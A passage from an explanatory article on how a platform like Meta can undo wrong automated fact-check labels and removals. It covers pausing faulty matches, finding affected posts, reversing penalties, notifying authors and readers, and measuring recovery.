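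The case concerned removals, but wrong labels can spread the same way. Meta's fact-check labels also rely on matching, and Meta can set a bank to add a warning screen instead of deleting a post. Unlike a removal, a label shows the accusation to everyone who sees the post, so correcting a wrong label means informing readers as well as the author.

### What the Board asked for

The Board made three recommendations. The table shows their status in Meta's March 2026 report on the Oversight Board, which covers the second half of 2025, and in Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* list, updated in June 2026.

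| Recommendation | Meta's commitment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess banked images that attract many appeals and many successful ones | Implement in part | Complete |
| Limit the time between flagging a banked image for review and removing it from the bank | Implement in part | Complete in the March report, but "in progress" on the June list |
| Publish error rates for wrongly banked content under each policy | No further action | Closed |

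The June list may have an outdated entry for the second recommendation. Meta also uses "complete" for recommendations it has only partly implemented. In another case, the Board asked Meta to notify Instagram users when it puts a warning screen on their posts. Meta marked that recommendation complete while acknowledging that it doesn't explicitly notify them.

Meta rejected the third recommendation, saying that error rates for individual banks could confuse people because a later step may correct a bank's mistake. That is a fair reason to publish the final error rate too. But the later step in this case was an appeal, which corrected only the posts whose authors appealed and won.

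### Stop the rule or verdict

The first step in recovery is to stop the software from making more mistakes. Otherwise, new wrong labels will appear while the operator removes the old ones.

Meta now pauses enforcement when a banked image produces an unusually high number of matches. If nobody reviews the image within a target time, which Meta has shared only with the Board, the pause becomes permanent. Meta, rather than the people who posted the image, therefore bears the consequences of a slow review. But a viral hoax also produces many matches, so a review backlog could let it spread without a label.

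An alarm based on the number of matches can also miss a wrong verdict that affects only a few hundred posts. Appeals can reveal those cases. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, if a large enough share of appeals succeed. Some teams had the circuit breaker at the time, and Meta expected more to adopt it.

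Both alarms need to cover every kind of rule, including keywords and fact-checks, not just image banks. In 2025 the Board asked Meta for a similar alarm for banned symbols, and Meta was still assessing the idea as of the June 2026 list.

Once reviewers confirm the mistake, the operator deletes the verdict or narrows it to the posts it correctly describes. Meta also moves wrongly banked images to "ignore" banks so that the software skips them. This is risky when the genuine picture closely resembles a fake, because an "ignore" entry loose enough to cover cropped or captioned copies of the genuine picture could also exempt the fake. The software should compare each new post with both versions, treat it like the closer one, and send near-ties to a human reviewer.

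The wrong verdict may also exist outside the matching system. If the operator used it to train a classifier, or stored it where a language model fact-checker searches for evidence, the operator has to correct those copies too.

### Find every post it touched

The search for affected posts is easy if the operator recorded, for each label, which verdict or rule produced it, which software version applied it, and what else happened to the post. Without that record, the operator has to run the old software again and hope it makes the same matches.

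The search has to go back further than the day of the mistake. Meta can set a bank to check only new uploads or to scan posts already on the platform. The second setting is how software could remove a cartoon that had been up for 16 months. The search should also include posts that the system demoted without labelling and posts that users deleted after seeing the label, because the strikes for deleted posts remain.

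Some posts that share a fact-check with a wrongly labelled photograph will contain the doctored version and should keep their labels. If the mistake depends only on the picture, reviewers can group identical pictures and judge one from each group, so 12,000 posts might require only 300 decisions. If captions matter, reviewers have to check those too.

When there are too many posts to review quickly, the operator can check a sample to decide what to do with the whole group. Under the earlier 80% threshold for labelling, if more than a fifth of the sampled labels are wrong, the operator should remove all the labels in that group and restore the correct ones after review.

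### Reverse every effect

The operator should repair all the affected posts without waiting for appeals. Meta already states this principle for posts it removes or covers with a warning under its own rules. According to Meta's *Restored content* (October 2022), one person's appeal is enough to restore every post of the same content that Meta wrongly removed. In the cartoon case, which the Board had decided only weeks earlier, 210 successful appeals had not led Meta to restore all the posts.

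For fact-check ratings, Instagram's 2024 help page lists what changes after a successful correction or dispute. The table compares that list with the penalties Meta describes and the losses they cause.

| Effect of a wrong rating | What Instagram lists when the rating changes |
|---|---|
| Label on the post | Meta removes it |
| Demotion of the post | Meta stops it |
| Strike | Meta no longer counts it |
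| Advertising restrictions | Ads "may be allowed to run" |
| 90-day demotion of the account's other posts | Not listed |
| Warning shown to people who try to follow the account | Not listed |
| Income lost during the penalty | Not listed |
| Views lost while the label was up | Not listed |

Removing a strike should end any account penalty that depended on it, but Instagram doesn't promise that. An operator should recalculate the account's whole history as if the wrong rating had never happened. If three strikes trigger a penalty and an account has two deserved strikes and one wrong one, deleting the wrong strike should end the penalty, restore the account to recommendations and remove the warning to new followers. It should also cancel any harsher penalty that followed, since Meta pushes an account's posts even lower if it keeps sharing content labeled as misinformation.

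Letting an account earn money again doesn't replace what it lost. If a page normally earned €40 a day and lost its earnings for 20 days, the operator could pay it €800. An estimate based on past earnings will be rough, especially for a newsroom that would have had more readers than usual during a major story, but paying nothing would certainly undercompensate the account.

Nobody can fully restore the audience that a news post loses to a wrong label. If a post gets half of its remaining views every six hours, it has had 94% of its total views after a day. Showing the post to more people later won't help if it said that a road was closed that morning. If the post is still useful, such as a report on a lead test, the operator could offer the author a second round of distribution. The author should decide whether to accept, because the facts may have changed since the post was written.

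### Tell the people who posted

If an operator removes a label without telling the author, she may not know whether the label was a mistake or whether the strike still counts. Meta reportedly removed the label on the G7 photograph without comment. A useful message identifies the post, explains what went wrong, lists each effect the operator has reversed, and gives the dates. It also says she doesn't need to appeal and includes a public link she can show to anyone who saw the label.

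Authors whose other posts lost readers during a wrongful account penalty also need a message, because they may not have connected the drop with one label. People who lost an earlier appeal over the same mistake need one too. The Colombian user had received two different wrong reasons, and restoring the post without a message would not have explained either of them.

The operator should also inform people who reported the post, or they may report it again. In 2022 the Board recommended that Meta notify users whenever it changed its first decision about content they had reported. Meta marks this recommendation as complete.

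### Tell the readers

A platform can usually work out from its logs who saw a label. Meta already notifies people who shared a post if a fact-checker later rates it, so contacting readers after the event is practical. A withdrawal might read:

> On 4 March you saw a "False information" label on a photo of a lead-test certificate. The label was our mistake and the certificate is genuine. Our software wrongly matched it to an edited copy that shows a different result.

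Such a message is less certain to restore readers' belief in the post. Information can keep influencing people after they learn it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a classic experiment, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. Early on, they read that there were paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. Many still blamed the paint or gas when they answered questions about the fire, even if they remembered the correction. Corrections worked better when they supplied another cause, such as arson.

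By the same reasoning, some readers may keep doubting a true post after the platform withdraws its label. Telling them why the label appeared should help, because they then have another explanation for the accusation, such as "our software confused it with an edited copy." A withdrawn label differs from the warehouse fire in that the post is still there with its evidence, which may make the withdrawal easier to accept. But readers who learn that one label was wrong may start to doubt correct labels.

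A late withdrawal could also do harm by repeating an accusation that readers had forgotten or never noticed. In Wack and Warren's American experiment, fact-checks made readers doubt other true statements, but this doubt had disappeared a week later. Operators should therefore send withdrawals quickly, starting with the readers whom the label most clearly affected, such as those who opened the fact-check or cancelled a share. The message to people who cancelled a share can include a button to share the post.

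An operator can test all this by randomly assigning readers of a wrongly labelled post to one of three groups. The first group sees the label disappear without notice, the second gets a short notice that the label was withdrawn, and the third gets the notice with an explanation. The operator then asks readers whether they believe the post, trust its author, and believe a later, correct label. It should ask again a week later and compare the answers with those of similar readers who never saw the wrong label.

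The test doesn't have to be large. About 920 readers per group would give the operator an 80% chance of detecting the difference if withdrawing the label restored half of the 13-point loss of belief found in the ChatGPT experiment, raising belief from 50% to 56.5%.

### Record the cause and retest

The operator should record what failed, when the first wrong label appeared, who or what detected it, and how long each repair took. In 2023, Meta was developing a tool to distinguish technical mistakes, such as a bad match, from human ones, such as adding the wrong image to the bank. The distinction matters because changing how strictly the software matched images wouldn't have helped with the cartoon. The software had correctly found copies of an image that should never have been in the bank.

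Adding another reviewer may not help either. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this kind. Either two reviewers made the same mistake or the two-reviewer requirement wasn't met, and the Board's decision doesn't establish which.

Before restarting the system, the operator should test it on the posts it wrongly labelled and on false posts it labelled correctly, because a repair that stops it from labelling a genuine photograph may also stop it from labelling doctored copies. The operator should then keep the wrongly labelled posts in a permanent test set to catch any later software update that brings the fault back.

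### Measure the recovery

Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes counting wrong actions to see how mistakes affect people and whether a change to the system has caused more of them. But a platform that repairs 10,000 mistakes in an hour and one that leaves them for a month would have the same count. Four other measures show the difference:

- **Time to correction** runs from the first wrong label on a post until the operator has reversed all its effects. Starting the clock when somebody flags the problem, as the Board's second recommendation does, leaves out the time it took to notice.
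- **Share of affected posts repaired** has to include posts that nobody appealed. The operator can check for missed posts by reviewing a random sample of the labels that remain.
- **Share of views under the wrong label** shows how much of the audience saw the accusation.
- **Repeat errors** are repaired posts that the system wrongly labels again.

The operator should calculate each measure separately for each group. Suppose software confuses a genuine lead-test certificate with a doctored copy and wrongly labels 10,000 posts, 8,000 in language A and 2,000 in language B. A week later, the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

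| | Language A | Language B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to correction | 10 hours | 52 hours | 12 hours |
| Posts repaired | 7,600 (95%) | 1,200 (60%) | 8,800 (88%) |
| Views under the wrong label | 1.6 million of 4 million (40%) | 0.8 million of 1 million (80%) | 2.4 million of 5 million (48%) |
| Repaired posts wrongly labelled again | 76 (1%) | 60 (5%) | 136 (1.5%) |

Recovery looks fairly quick in the totals, but two-fifths of the posts in language B still have the wrong label. Perhaps many of them show a translated screenshot of the certificate, and the operator searched only for the original. If so, it would need to search for the translation, repair the other 800 posts and add the screenshot to its tests.

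View counts can also understate the harm done by a wrong label. Suppose that, without demotion, a post would have had 1,000 views while it was wrongly labelled and 500 afterwards, so that 67% of its views came under the label. If demotion cut the first 1,000 views to 200, the share falls to 29%, even though the author lost 800 views. The operator therefore has to estimate the missing views by comparing the post with similar ones that the system left alone.
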